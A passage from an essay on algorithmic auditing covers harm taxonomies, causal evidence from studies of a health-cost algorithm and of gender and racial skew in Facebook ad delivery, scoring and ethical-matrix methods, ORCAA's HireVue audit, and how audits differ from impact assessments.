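| Allocative | Loss of opportunities or money | Non-discrimination, where the loss is uneven |
| Quality of service | Alienation, extra effort and lost benefits for groups that a system serves badly | Non-discrimination |
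| Interpersonal | Loss of control, violence, damage to health, violations of privacy | Privacy and autonomy |
| Societal | Damage to knowledge, culture, politics, the economy or the environment | None (they refer to an outside list of societal harms) |

The longer list would help an auditor notice harms that someone thinking mainly of jobs and loans could overlook. One of its examples is a woman who kept receiving advertisements for maternity clothes after a miscarriage. Another is speech recognition, where one study found word error rates of 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers, and some users changed how they talked so that the software would understand them.

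The longer list also has gaps. Shelby and colleagues define allocative and quality-of-service harms mainly as disadvantages to particular social groups, so a hiring tool that wrongly rejected 40% of qualified applicants in every group would fit neither category well. Brown and colleagues, by contrast, note that even an error that affects all groups equally can matter ethically.

### Does the list settle the result?

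A critic can object that an auditor finds only the harms on the list, so whoever writes the list decides the outcome. For example, if the list contained only lost jobs and homes, an auditor of the search advertisements in Sweeney's study would report no more than a possible harm. Shelby and colleagues classify the same advertisements as demeaning to Black people, so an auditor using their list would report the display itself as a harm, based on the same evidence.

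Even a broad review involves choices about which harms count and whose views are included. Shelby and colleagues used "allocative harm" and "representational harm" as search terms because these ideas were already dominant in machine learning research, and both became main categories in their taxonomy. They acknowledge that their sources mostly reflect Eurocentric views and omit the work of community advocates, and that any taxonomy can draw attention away from the harms it leaves out.

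The 2021 method gives the audit's users considerable control over which interests are listed. A regulator considers the interests it may legitimately regulate, and someone who wants a general ethical assessment considers those they find relevant. A company that commissioned an audit for its own purposes could presumably choose a list that suits it.

One answer is to take the list of rights from the law. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, very large platforms and search engines must assess their effects on the rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Auditors did not write the Charter, so they cannot drop an inconvenient right from it. However, *Click, Branch, Audit* (2026), a toolkit for these assessments, points out that the Act leaves open which rights to prioritise and which indicators can credibly show an infringement. Auditors therefore still have discretion over how to measure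 effects on those rights. A list of rights also omits interests that no right protects, as in the case of the fairly rejected applicant.

Auditors can also ask the people affected. Hasan and colleagues found that interviews with job applicants can reveal concerns that others would not think of. Such interviews are probably the best remedy for an auditor's limited experience, but someone has to choose whom to interview, and people cannot report a profile they have never heard of. They may also fail to mention a welfare interest, such as their health, if they have never connected it with the software.

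The auditor can also publish reasons. Brown and colleagues want a written justification for each judgement about how strongly a feature of the system bears on an interest. The auditor could also record who proposed each interest on the list and why others were left out, so that readers could dispute an omission. But many assessments are private. Hasan and colleagues had to invent their examples because of confidentiality agreements, and they agree with each client on which parts of an evaluation to make public.

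The objection is correct that the list of rights and interests limits what an audit can find. But the list doesn't determine the result, since an auditor who lists privacy may still find that the system protects it well. Publishing the list, with reasons, seems the minimum, because otherwise outsiders can't tell whether a system with a clean audit is harmless or the audit left out the rights and interests it harms.

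### When interests conflict

A complete list of rights and interests can make the auditor's task harder, since protecting one interest may damage another. For example, job applicants have an interest both in having a hiring tool tested for racial bias and in keeping their race private, but an auditor needs to know their race to run the test. Hasan and colleagues recommend asking people to identify their own race, but warn about the risks to privacy and about uses of the data that people did not expect.

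In other cases the interests belong to different people. If a hospital lowers the passing score on its tool for screening surgeons, it will turn away fewer good surgeons, which helps applicants, but let through more bad ones, which endangers patients. Changing the passing score can't help one group without hurting the other, so the hospital can help both only by improving the tool itself.

Theories of rights offer limited help. Ronald Dworkin compared rights to trumps, which beat ordinary social aims such as increasing national wealth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that some rights override others, as when an ambulance with its siren on has priority over a driver who would otherwise have the right of way. Raz rejects the idea of trumps and holds that rights must be weighed against other valuable ends. Either approach still requires a judgement about how much the applicants'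 claim to fair consideration matters compared with the patients' safety.

The 2021 definition requires the auditor to identify the impacts on the applicants and on the patients, but contains no rule for ranking them. An auditor who recommends a particular passing score has put one group's interests ahead of the other's, and should state how many applicants and patients the score would affect and why the trade-off is acceptable.

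## Identifying the features and situations that cause harm

After establishing who is worse off, an auditor still has to identify the situations or features that "give rise to" the harm. This requires a causal claim, and Brown and colleagues did not specify how much an auditor must show to support one.

On a weak reading, the auditor has to name the conditions under which the harm occurs, while a strong reading also requires naming a component of the system, or of its use, whose change would remove the harm. Suppose a bank's loan tool produces wrongful refusals mainly among self-employed applicants at busy branches. An auditor who reports this has satisfied the weak reading, and the bank can recheck those applications. But the bank still doesn't know what to change. Busy branches may also employ the newest loan officers, so the cause could be the workload, the officers' inexperience, or a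 score that misjudges irregular incomes.

The 2021 article supports both readings. The word "situations" suggests conditions, but Brown and colleagues also expected vendors and buyers to use audits to find remedies, which requires some idea of what a change would do.

The strong reading is close to the way statisticians think about causes. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018), in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, say informally that X causes Y if at least two different interventions on X would lead to different probability distributions of Y. Records of past decisions rarely show whether X causes Y. In *The long road to fairer algorithms*, Kusner and Loftus (2020) imagine data on visa applicants' countries, religions, jobs and results. The data could look the same whether or not religion influenced the officials' decisions. The auditor therefore needs an experiment or outside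 knowledge of how officials decide.

The strong reading needs two qualifications. Few changes remove a harm completely, so a large reduction should be enough. And switching a system off removes every harm it does, so a change should count only if the system can still serve its purpose.

### Where the cause can lie

Any component of an algorithmic system can cause harm even when the others work as intended. In this table, the target is the quantity a model predicts, and the objective is what the system is meant to achieve with its predictions.

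| Component | How it can cause harm | A change that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Smartphone data overrepresent people who can afford smartphones | Retrain the model on a sample that matches the population |
| Target | A tool for finding patients in need predicts their costs instead | Retrain the model with another target |
| Objective | A system that maximises clicks shows a job mostly to men | Run the same advertisement with another goal |
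| Decision threshold | A landlord rejects every applicant who scores below a cutoff | Recalculate the decisions with slightly different cutoffs |
| Interface | Recruiters contact only the candidates on the first page | Shuffle the order of the candidates |
| Use of the output | A loan officer treats a score as final | Have officers judge the same files with and without the score |

Brown and colleagues give the smartphone and landlord examples, and would also ask the landlord how the cutoff was chosen. A model's inputs can also cause harm. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes a stroke model that relied on colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury. These aren't relevant to strokes, but they are signs that a patient uses a lot of health care, so the model could work less well for people who rarely see a doctor.

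Two banks may buy the same loan tool, and officers at one may refuse everyone with a low score while officers at the other ask for more documents. Brown and colleagues accept that such differences can lead to very different audit results for technically identical algorithms. Comparing the banks would suggest that the officers' practice causes the difference in results, but the banks may also have different customers. Giving the same files to the same officers, with and without the score, would be a better test.

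As an example of a harmful interface, Lam and colleagues describe a hiring system that displays candidates in pages, where those on the first page are much more likely to hear from a recruiter. Suppose, with invented figures, that 50 people apply from each of two groups, A and B. The software passes 40 from each group, then puts 16 from group A and 4 from group B on the first page. Auditors often calculate an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. If "selected" means passed by the software, both rates are 80% and the ratio is 1. If it means shown on the first page, the rates are 32% and 8%, and group B's ratio is 0.25. Lam and colleagues want an auditor who discovers the pagination to tell whoever checks the ratios, so that person can judge whether the measure is appropriate.

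### A health-risk algorithm that predicted cost

The model for later work on causes is *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), a study of a commercial product that helps American hospitals choose patients for extra care. This care includes dedicated nurses and additional appointments, which are expensive, so hospitals use a risk score to find the patients who need it most. By industry estimates, such tools scored about 200 million people in the United States each year.

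The researchers used records from one large academic hospital for 2013 to 2015, covering 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients. The hospital automatically put forward anyone above the 97th percentile of risk, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same scores.

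Obermeyer and colleagues estimated how this affected access to care by simulating a fairer selection. They replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. In the simulation, the Black share of patients selected automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The software did not use race as an input, so removing race could not have fixed the problem. Unlike most outside researchers, Obermeyer and colleagues knew what the manufacturer had trained the software to predict, which was each patient's total medical costs. It predicted these about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to have costs of $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But Black patients' costs were $1,801 a year lower than those of white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so an accurate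 forecast of costs understated how ill Black patients were.

All of these patients had insurance, so lack of coverage cannot explain the lower spending. The researchers suggest that poorer patients may struggle to travel to a clinic or take time away from work and children. Distrust and doctors' prejudices may also matter. The researchers cite a trial in which Black patients, randomly assigned to Black or white doctors, accepted more preventive care from Black doctors.

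The evidence against the cost target had so far come from patterns in the records. The researchers then ran an experiment in which they trained three new models on the same data and in the same way, again without race, and varied only the target. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Target | Black share of these patients | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic illnesses |
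|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total costs nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The illness model was worse at finding expensive patients but better at finding sick ones. Only the target differed between the models, so it must explain the change. The strong reading requires this kind of evidence.

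The researchers contacted the manufacturer only after completing their analysis. The company repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients nationwide and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. Together, the researchers and the company tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted costs, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They then began an unpaid collaboration to develop a better version of the algorithm for future release.

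Later researchers drew a general warning from the case. The bias checklist includes "label bias" and a question about whether a model's target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that the cost target would have passed a conventional validity check, because cost is well measured and reliably predicts the use of care.

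### Isolating a platform's choices with paired advertisements

Researchers who study an advertising platform rarely know its targets or have its data. They can still run experiments, because anyone can buy an advertisement.

An advertiser on Facebook chooses a budget and the users who may see the ad. Whenever the platform has space to show one of those users an ad, it holds an auction. The winner depends partly on the bid and partly on the platform's prediction of how the user will respond. If a job ad then reaches mostly men, the platform is only one suspect. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, list four possible sources of the skew:

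- The advertiser may have targeted men.
- The platform's delivery algorithm may favour them.
- The advertiser may have chosen a goal, such as applications instead of views, that men and women respond to differently.
- More men may have been online, or rival advertisers may have outbid the job ad for women.

In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) separated the platform's choices from other influences on who saw an ad. They ran sets of ads at the same time, with the same budget and target audience, and varied only the ad. Targeting, competition and the time of day therefore affected every ad alike and could not explain differences in who saw each one.

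Keeping the budget constant mattered because budget affected who saw the ads. When the researchers ran identical ads with different budgets, the audience ranged from over 55% men on the lowest budgets to under 45% men on the highest. This fits an earlier hypothesis that women cost more to reach, so advertisers with small budgets lose the auctions to show them ads.

With equal budgets, an ad about bodybuilding reached an audience that was over 75% male on average, and an ad about cosmetics reached one that was over 90% female. Most of the difference came from the picture. The platform might have been classifying the picture itself, or it might have been learning from the users who clicked.

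To test whether users' reactions or Facebook's own image classification was steering ads, Ali and colleagues made stereotypically masculine and feminine pictures 98% transparent, so that people saw a blank white square but a computer could still read the image. Among all US users, the invisible masculine pictures reached audiences that were roughly 60% male, and the invisible feminine ones reached audiences that were roughly 45% male. Users could not have been reacting to pictures they couldn't see, so the researchers concluded that Facebook was classifying images automatically and using the result to steer ads, though they could not tell exactly how the classifier worked.

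The researchers found similar skews in realistic job and housing ads. Audiences for lumber job ads were over 90% male and over 70% white, while audiences for janitor job ads were over 65% female and over 75% Black. Some housing ads reached audiences that were over 72% Black, while others reached audiences that were only 51% Black. Facebook did not report viewers' race, so the researchers used North Carolina voter records to upload white voters from some regions and Black voters from others. They could then infer viewers' race from Facebook's report of where people saw the ad. For the housing ads, they also swapped the regions to rule out local differences in demand as the cause.

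A platform could reply that more men are qualified to be lumberjacks. US law allows employers to prefer people with genuine occupational qualifications, so a skewed audience is not necessarily evidence of discrimination. Imana and colleagues addressed this by pairing ads for jobs that require similar qualifications but have different proportions of men and women. One pair was for delivery drivers at Domino's, where 98% of drivers were men, and at Instacart, where more than half were women.

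The comparison works even though the researchers could not see who was online. Let s₁ and s₂ be the proportions of women among the people who saw the two ads, and o the proportion of women among the qualified users who were online. If the platform ignores gender and everything associated with it except qualifications, both s₁ and s₂ should be close to o. The researchers do not know o, but they don't need to, because they can compare s₁ with s₂ directly. They used a standard test, where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two audiences and s is the proportion of women in both combined:

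Z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[s(1 − s)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

A Z value above 1.96 counts as statistically significant. For example, if each ad reached 1,000 people, and women made up 55% of one audience and 45% of the other, Z would be about 4.5.

On Facebook, the Domino's ad reached a significantly higher proportion of men than the Instacart ad, but the difference was not significant on LinkedIn. This shows that the method can produce different results for different platforms, though the LinkedIn result doesn't prove that LinkedIn's algorithm is neutral.

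Paired ads isolate the effect of the delivery algorithm more clearly than the effect of any component within it. Men and women may respond differently to the two brands, and the platform may have learned this from their clicks. The platform would still be choosing to act on that pattern, but an engineer trying to fix it would need to know whether the fault lay in the data or in the goal of maximising responses. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (2024) describes paired ads as the only known way to isolate the delivery algorithm's role in discrimination. It also notes the practical obstacle that auditors need to know the demographics of the people who saw the ads.

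An auditor who has data about the people in a ranking can use statistics instead of pairing. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* presents a test for auditors who know candidates' features, group membership and positions but not the formula behind the ranking. The test removes the influence of the known legitimate features, such as education, and checks whether group membership is still associated with position. The result depends on those features being complete and legitimate. If the auditor lacks data on a relevant qualification, its effect may look like bias.

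A study from 2025 used paired ads to find the cause of a different harm. In 2022 Meta, Facebook's owner, settled a case with the US Department of Justice over discrimination in housing ads. *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024) reports that Meta introduced its Variance Reduction System for housing ads in 2023 and later extended it to ads for jobs and credit. The system compares an ad's audience with the users eligible to see it, and adjusts bids to bring the two closer. If men and women each account for half of the eligible views but men receive 40% of the actual views, the variance is 0.1, because a tenth of the views would have to move from women to men.

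Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, ran the same ads with and without this system. The system reduced the variance, but the ads reached fewer people and cost more per person reached. An advertiser with a fixed budget would therefore tell fewer people about a home or a job. They also tested an alternative that splits the advertiser's budget. It reached more people in every demographic group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost. The smaller audience was therefore a result of how Meta had implemented fairer delivery, rather than a necessary effect of it.

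### Harm without a known cause

*Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, found that commercial software for classifying people's gender from photographs of their faces performed worse on darker-skinned women than on other people. It tested the software from the outside and did not identify which component caused the disparity, which raises the question of whether the study was an audit.

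There are good reasons to count the study as an audit even though it does not identify the cause of the disparity. Brown and colleagues cite it when they describe what audits of facial recognition have examined. *Problematic Machine Behavior* gives the study's question about darker-skinned women as an example of what audits investigate, and its definition does not require finding a cause. Companies also control the data and code that would reveal the cause, so if only studies that find the cause counted as audits, a company could prevent outsiders from auditing it by keeping its system secret. A company that learns of a disparity can look for the cause itself.

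A disparity alone arguably doesn't show what to repair. Kusner and Loftus think that software that struggles to detect Black people's faces was probably trained on photographs of mostly white people. That is plausible, and if they are right, the remedy is a more varied set of photographs. But more varied photographs would help little if the fault lay in how cameras expose dark skin.

Even on the weak reading, the auditor should name a condition in the system or its use, such as poor lighting or an employer's reliance on the software to check identities. *Gender Shades* does not meet this requirement by finding that errors are common when the photograph shows a darker-skinned woman. That finding only describes who is affected, which the first half of the definition already requires. If it also satisfied the second half, every study that found a disparity between groups would automatically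 identify a cause, and the second half would add nothing.

Like Sweeney's study of search advertisements, *Gender Shades* is therefore an audit in the ordinary sense but only a partial one under the 2021 definition. It is partial because someone still has to find the cause, not because the research is flawed. The company is usually in the best position to find it.

### Several causes at once

The strong reading refers to "the component" whose change would remove the harm, but there may be more than one such component. In the hospital study, the cost target caused harm only because Black patients received less care than equally ill white patients. With equal access to care, predicting costs might have been harmless.

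The doctors were also part of the explanation, since they could override the score. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled in the programme. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, so the doctors corrected very little. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each level of the score would have raised the Black share to 26.9%, and choosing by predicted health alone would have raised it to 29.2%. The hospital could therefore have achieved most of the improvement either by replacing the score or by giving doctors a better way to choose among patients with similar scores.

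When causes interact, an auditor cannot divide the harm between them. Suppose two banks each wrongly refuse 40 applicants a year, and both use a biased credit score and have careless loan officers.

| Change | Wrongful refusals at the first bank | Wrongful refusals at the second bank |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 40 |
| Correct the score | 8 | 36 |
| Retrain the officers | 5 | 37 |
| Do both | 4 | 4 |

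At the first bank, most of the harm occurs when a careless officer accepts a biased score, so fixing either problem prevents most of it. Correcting the score prevents 32 refusals, retraining the officers prevents 35, and doing both prevents only 36. Because these effects overlap, it makes no sense to ask what share of the harm each problem caused.

The second bank refuses anyone whom either the score or the officer rejects, and both tend to misjudge the same people. Changing only one therefore achieves almost nothing, because the other still rejects most of those people. An auditor who tested the changes one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither the score nor the officers mattered much.

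The remedy is to test changes in combination, but this quickly becomes impractical. If each of six components can be left alone or changed, there are 64 combinations, and an auditor will rarely have the time or permission to try them all. Interviews with staff and knowledge of similar systems can help the auditor choose which combinations to test.

Sometimes the auditor can't change one of the causes. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* argues that inequality in networks can arise from how the pattern of connections interacts with the system's objective. For instance, if a social network suggests contacts who already have many connections, people at its edges may become harder to find. The company can't change its users' friendships, but it can change how it chooses suggestions. The phrase "situations and/or features" in the 2021 definition allows the auditor to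 report both causes and recommend changing the one the company controls.

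## The scoring method built on the definition

Retraining a model or buying paired advertisements takes data, money and access that many auditors lack. Brown and colleagues proposed an easier procedure. The auditor scores features of the system, judges how much each feature matters to each stakeholder interest, and looks for features that score poorly and matter a lot.

### From purpose to result

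The auditor first settles what the audit is for, because a regulator, a vendor and a parent will read the same result differently. The auditor then describes the context: who uses the software and what they think it is for, what happens to its output, whether a person can intervene, how often the vendor updates the software, and how well the training data represent the people it will be used on. For the essay-marking software, the auditor needs to know whether teachers check the marks and whether the vendor trains later versions on the students' essays.

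The auditor then lists the stakeholders' interests and, separately, scores the system on 13 metrics in five categories.

| Category | Metrics | A question about the essay software |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Societal bias, statistical bias | Do poorer students get lower marks than their essays deserve? |
| Effectiveness | Accuracy, stability and repeatability, efficiency of data use | Does the same essay get the same mark twice? |
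| Transparency | Transparency of architecture, of use, and of data use and collection; explainability | Do students know what happens to their essays? |
| Direct impacts | Potential for misuse and abuse, infringement of legal rights | Could the school use the software to monitor students' opinions? |
| Security and access | Security of the algorithm's use, security of the data | Who can read the stored essays? |

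A low score always means poor performance, so badly biased software gets a low score for societal bias. The auditor can use numbers from 1 to 5, labels such as "bad" and "good", or a written account. Brown and colleagues consider the written account the most informative.

A relevancy matrix connects the scores to the interests. For each interest and metric, the auditor rates how much poor performance on the metric would threaten the interest. This rating should depend only on the context, not on the system's actual scores. Each combination then has a pair of values, the metric's score and its relevance to the interest. A pair of (low, high) indicates a possible negative impact.

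### The essay software

Brown and colleagues rate the relevance of two metrics to two of the students' interests but give no metric scores, so the findings and scores here are invented. Suppose an auditor finds that the software marks poorer students' essays half a grade lower than experienced teachers do, and that the school has never told students that the vendor keeps their work. Both metrics would get a low score.

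| Student interest | Societal bias (score: low) | Transparency of data use and collection (score: low) |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Low relevance: (low, low) | High relevance: (low, high) |
| Non-discrimination | High relevance: (low, high) | Medium relevance: (low, medium) |

Biased marks reveal nothing about a student, so they hardly threaten privacy. Secrecy about data is somewhat relevant to discrimination, because the vendor might use students' essays to update the software and make an existing bias worse.

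A regulator looks only at the interests it has authority over. If it deals with discrimination in schools, its only finding is the biased marks. To manage its risks, the vendor needs a detailed explanation of both (low, high) pairs and ways to fix them, perhaps by retraining the model and telling students about the stored essays. A parent who wants a general ethical assessment can protest over poor performance on almost any metric that matters to an interest they care about. That parent might add the (low, medium) pair and have three findings, but nobody acts on the (low, low) pair.

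### Does a flag show that anyone was harmed?

Suppose the vendor has been selling the essays to advertisers all along. It then discloses this in a clear notice, which every student signs because the course is compulsory. An auditor who scores only what students know would raise the transparency score to high. The privacy flag would disappear, although the vendor would still be selling the essays. A careful auditor might catch the sale under another metric, such as potential for misuse, but only by considering what happens to the students as well as how open the vendor is.

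The relevance rating handles some other cases better. If teachers ignore the software and re-mark every essay, its bias matters much less, and an auditor who understands the context will lower the rating. But a pair doesn't show how many students are affected, how much they lose or how they would have fared under a stated baseline. The pair could be (low, high) whether 20 students lose half a grade or 2,000 fail a course.

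The auditor therefore infers a threat to students from the score of a feature, but the 2021 definition, taken literally, requires an assessment of the negative impact itself. The test behind a score sometimes supplies this. For example, comparing the software's marks with the teachers' shows that particular students received lower marks than they should have. The audit then meets the first half of the definition because of the test and the written account, not the pair. The transparency score comes with no comparable evidence that anyone's privacy has suffered.

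The second half of the definition, identifying what gives rise to the impact, is easier to satisfy in its weak sense, since every flag names a feature. The scoring method doesn't satisfy the strong sense, because the relevance rating is a judgement and nobody has changed the feature to see whether the harm goes away. The list of metrics also omits how staff use the output, which Brown and colleagues considered important.

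The metrics are also hard to score independently. Ideally, the auditor would score each one without regard to the others or to anyone's interests. Yet the half-grade error would lower the scores for societal bias, statistical bias and accuracy, so one fault could produce three flags. Brown and colleagues admit that direct impacts "do not fit neatly" into their framework, because nobody can judge whether a system infringes rights without considering whose rights they are. The scoring method is thus weakest on these metrics, which are the closest to the definition and which Brown and colleagues call critically important for catching the most blatant abuses.

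The best defence of the method is that keeping the scores separate from the relevance ratings makes an audit harder to manipulate and easier to reuse. An auditor who wants to keep a client might respond to a very poor transparency score by rating transparency as less relevant. This is harder if a separate team has already fixed the relevance ratings. Brown and colleagues hope the separation will also expose circular reasoning and double counting. If a second school buys the same software, its auditor can reuse many of the scores and reconsider only the context. A school choosing between two products can use the same relevance ratings for both.

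A flag can also be useful before anyone is harmed, just as a fire inspector can report a locked exit before there is a fire. These are good reasons to use the method for comparing products and deciding where to investigate, but weaker reasons to accept a flag as a finding of harm. Repeatability also depends on detailed scoring rules, which Brown and colleagues left for later work. They did not test whether two auditors would give the same system the same scores.

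### Starting from the harms

In their risk assessments for clients, Hasan and colleagues start with possible harms and use them to decide which features to test. They group the harms by the product feature that contributes most to each, then rank them by risk relative to the closest alternative without AI.

For the essay software, the alternative is marking by teachers. All the figures here are invented, and the risk columns show magnitude times likelihood.

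| Harm to a student | Magnitude | Likelihood (software, teachers) | Risk (software, teachers) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark slightly too low | 1 | 10%, 12% | 0.10, 0.12 | −0.02 |
| Course wrongly failed | 20 | 1%, 0.2% | 0.20, 0.04 | +0.16 |
| Private writing leaked | 50 | 0.1%, 0.01% | 0.05, 0.005 | +0.045 |

Wrongful failure comes first by either measure. Slightly low marks are a larger risk than leaks when the software is considered alone, but they rank below leaks when it is compared with teachers, who give slightly low marks even more often. The ranking also depends on magnitudes that somebody has to choose. If a leak had a magnitude of 200 instead of 50, the difference would be 0.18 and leaks would come first.

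Assessors use the ranking to choose tests. If wrongful failure is the main concern, they should compare how often the software fails good essays by students from different backgrounds. For a hiring tool, Hasan and colleagues would also check whether it uses school names or hobbies as stand-ins for race or class. Small vendors often lack real CVs labelled with applicants' race and gender, so the assessors may need artificial ones that target the failures they fear most. The assessors in turn need the test results to complete the ranking.

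This procedure gives up some of the independence that the 2021 method was meant to have, because the assessor chooses tests with particular harms in mind. That seems worthwhile, since choosing a test for this reason doesn't determine its result, and Hasan and colleagues add two safeguards. They don't change the scope once they have agreed on the tests with the client, and they fix the test data before they start. They would prefer different people to assemble the data and run the tests, but their team was too small. A more serious weakness is that the client has to agree to any additional tests and could presumably refuse one that looked embarrassing.

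### The ethical matrix

O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), founded by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, uses a different table, the ethical matrix. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Auditing Algorithmic Risk* credits the underlying framework to the bioethicist Ben Mepham. Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025) add in *ECHO* that it was originally used to assess biotechnologies in food production.

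*Auditing Algorithmic Risk*, the regional edition of the magazine article in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, explains how the matrix works. Each row is a group of stakeholders and each column is a concern. ORCAA asks representatives of each group how the system could fail or succeed for them. It then colours each cell by how likely the problem is, how many people it would harm and how badly. Red means that the group could suffer grave harm or that the system breaks a firm constraint, such as a law. Yellow means some ethical worry, and green means none.

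In the article's example, a payments company uses software to block transactions that look fraudulent. Wrongly blocked payments are a major problem for customers and a moderate one for the company. Missed fraud harms the company, but honest customers don't mind it.

A cell in the relevancy matrix records how much a feature would matter if it were bad, while a cell in the ethical matrix records how serious a concern is for one group in a particular use of the system. The ethical matrix therefore combines the two judgements that Brown and colleagues wanted to keep apart, and is harder to reuse elsewhere. ORCAA accepts this limitation. On its website, it rejects the idea of a universal checklist and says that auditing will always need human discussion and judgement. The advantage is that stakeholders can raise harms that aren't on any list of metrics. The ethical matrix also includes benefits,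 which the 2021 definition leaves out.

The people who choose the rows and columns still have a lot of influence. DataIQ's *Assess biased algorithms with an ethical matrix* reports a talk in which O'Neil drew two matrices for COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The first represented the view of the news organisation ProPublica, which had found that Black defendants were twice as likely as white defendants to get a wrong high-risk rating, so the cell for false positives among Black defendants was red. The second represented the view of the software's maker, Northpointe, which defended COMPAS by other standards. One was predictive parity, which roughly means that a high-risk rating is equally likely to be right for either group.

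*Auditing Algorithmic Risk* contains a less deliberate example. In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, closed its helpline, laid off five paid staff and offered a chatbot called Tessa instead. Tessa gave some users harmful dieting advice. As a thought experiment, the article sketches an ethical matrix that might have revealed this risk beforehand. It has rows for the chatbot's users, users with eating disorders, the charity, the developer and practitioners such as psychologists. The helpline staff have no row, although they lost their jobs. ORCAA would normally interview stakeholders, which might have corrected the omission, but only if someone had thought to invite the staff.

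A concern has to be tested before it counts as a finding, so O'Neil (2023), in *Dealing with High Impact AI*, a statement for a US Senate forum, includes a step in which the auditor measures whether each concern is coming true and how large the problem is. Slides on the California State Assembly's *Algorithm Audits* (2025) end the process with statistical tests and remedies for the main risks. An auditor who takes these measurements comes closer to meeting the first half of the 2021 definition than one who stops at a pair of scores. The second half needs separate work, because a red cell doesn't necessarily show which feature or situation is the cause.

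*ECHO* describes a way to add causes to the table. Tantalaki and colleagues use types of bias, such as unrepresentative training data, as the columns and write the harms in the cells. They gave people and a language model short invented scenarios about disease diagnosis and hiring, and asked which harms would follow. An auditor could use such judgements to fill in a relevancy matrix so that it reflects more than one person's opinion. But the study measured which harms people find plausible, so it does not establish that the biases cause them.

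### Evidence of use

The best public account of the ethical matrix in use is ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020), about HireVue, whose software scores job candidates on recorded interviews and games. ORCAA examined one use of HireVue's ready-made tests for early-career candidates. Employers interviewed the highest scorers, rejected the lowest and had a person review the rest. ORCAA spoke to HireVue's own teams, a client, a researcher on AI fairness, and organisations representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates. The report does not list any candidates among those consulted.

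ORCAA concluded that the tests worked as advertised on fairness and bias. But the interviews raised a concern about candidates who can't or won't take the test, which a comparison of scores would have missed. HireVue's records suggested that some groups were more likely to give up after starting, but could not show who had given up before starting. Fortune's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021) reports that ORCAA advised the company to tell candidates more about the interview and how it would screen their answers.

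A measure can also improve without clear evidence that people are better off. HireVue sent about 5% of videos to a human reviewer because they contained too little to score, and the rate differed between ethnic groups. A major reason was that minority candidates more often gave very short answers, such as "I don't know". After checking that its training data included enough short answers, HireVue let the algorithm score them, which closed the gap in review rates. ORCAA doesn't report whether these candidates did better with the algorithm than with the human reviewers.

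The report also leaves out the completed matrix, and ORCAA took HireVue's word for which remedies it had carried out. The audit shouldn't get all the credit for the change described in Fortune's headline, because HireVue had begun phasing out facial analysis before the audit.

ORCAA also used the matrix when it helped Colorado implement a 2021 law against unfair discrimination in insurance. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, the rows came from the law, one for each protected group. The state's insurance regulator began with race and life insurance. Its draft rule told insurers to compare approvals and prices across races, after allowing for factors such as age and tobacco use. Differences that were statistically significant and larger than five percentage points would require further investigation.

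Most other work is confidential. In a 2026 interview, SuperDataScience's *Weapons of Math Destruction, Ten Years On*, O'Neil described a case against a payday lender in Illinois as one of the very few she is allowed to discuss, because it ended in a public settlement. The confidentiality agreements that bind Hasan and colleagues also prevent outsiders from checking how well their procedure worked.

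No public audit is known to include a completed relevancy matrix. BABL AI, the company Brown, Davidovic and Hasan belonged to, publishes audits of another kind. Lam and colleagues, who all worked there, report that since 2022 it has used their criterion audit for the checks of hiring software that New York City requires. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2025), on a test of job applicants' soft skills sold by the company Harver, is one of these audits.

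## How an audit differs from an impact assessment and a compliance check

BABL AI's published audits check whether a company has met a list of requirements. Under the impact-based definition, which three members of the firm wrote, an audit instead examines whom a system harms and what causes the harm. A critic could explain this mismatch by saying that the definition describes an impact assessment, an open-ended study of the effects a system may have, and that only a check against requirements is an audit. The label matters because someone who hears that a hospital's software has been audited will probably assume that an outsider checked it, when the hospital may only have written its own study.

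### Four practices under two names

In *Examining the Black Box* (2020), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found that people used "algorithm audit" and "algorithmic impact assessment" loosely, for four different practices.

| Practice | Usual evaluator | Timing | Older model | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias audit | Researchers, journalists | After deployment | Field experiments on discrimination | *Gender Shades* |
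| Regulatory inspection | Regulators, professional auditors | After deployment | Financial audits | Draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator |
| Risk assessment | The system's creator or buyer | Before deployment | Environmental impact assessments | The Canadian government's assessment tool |
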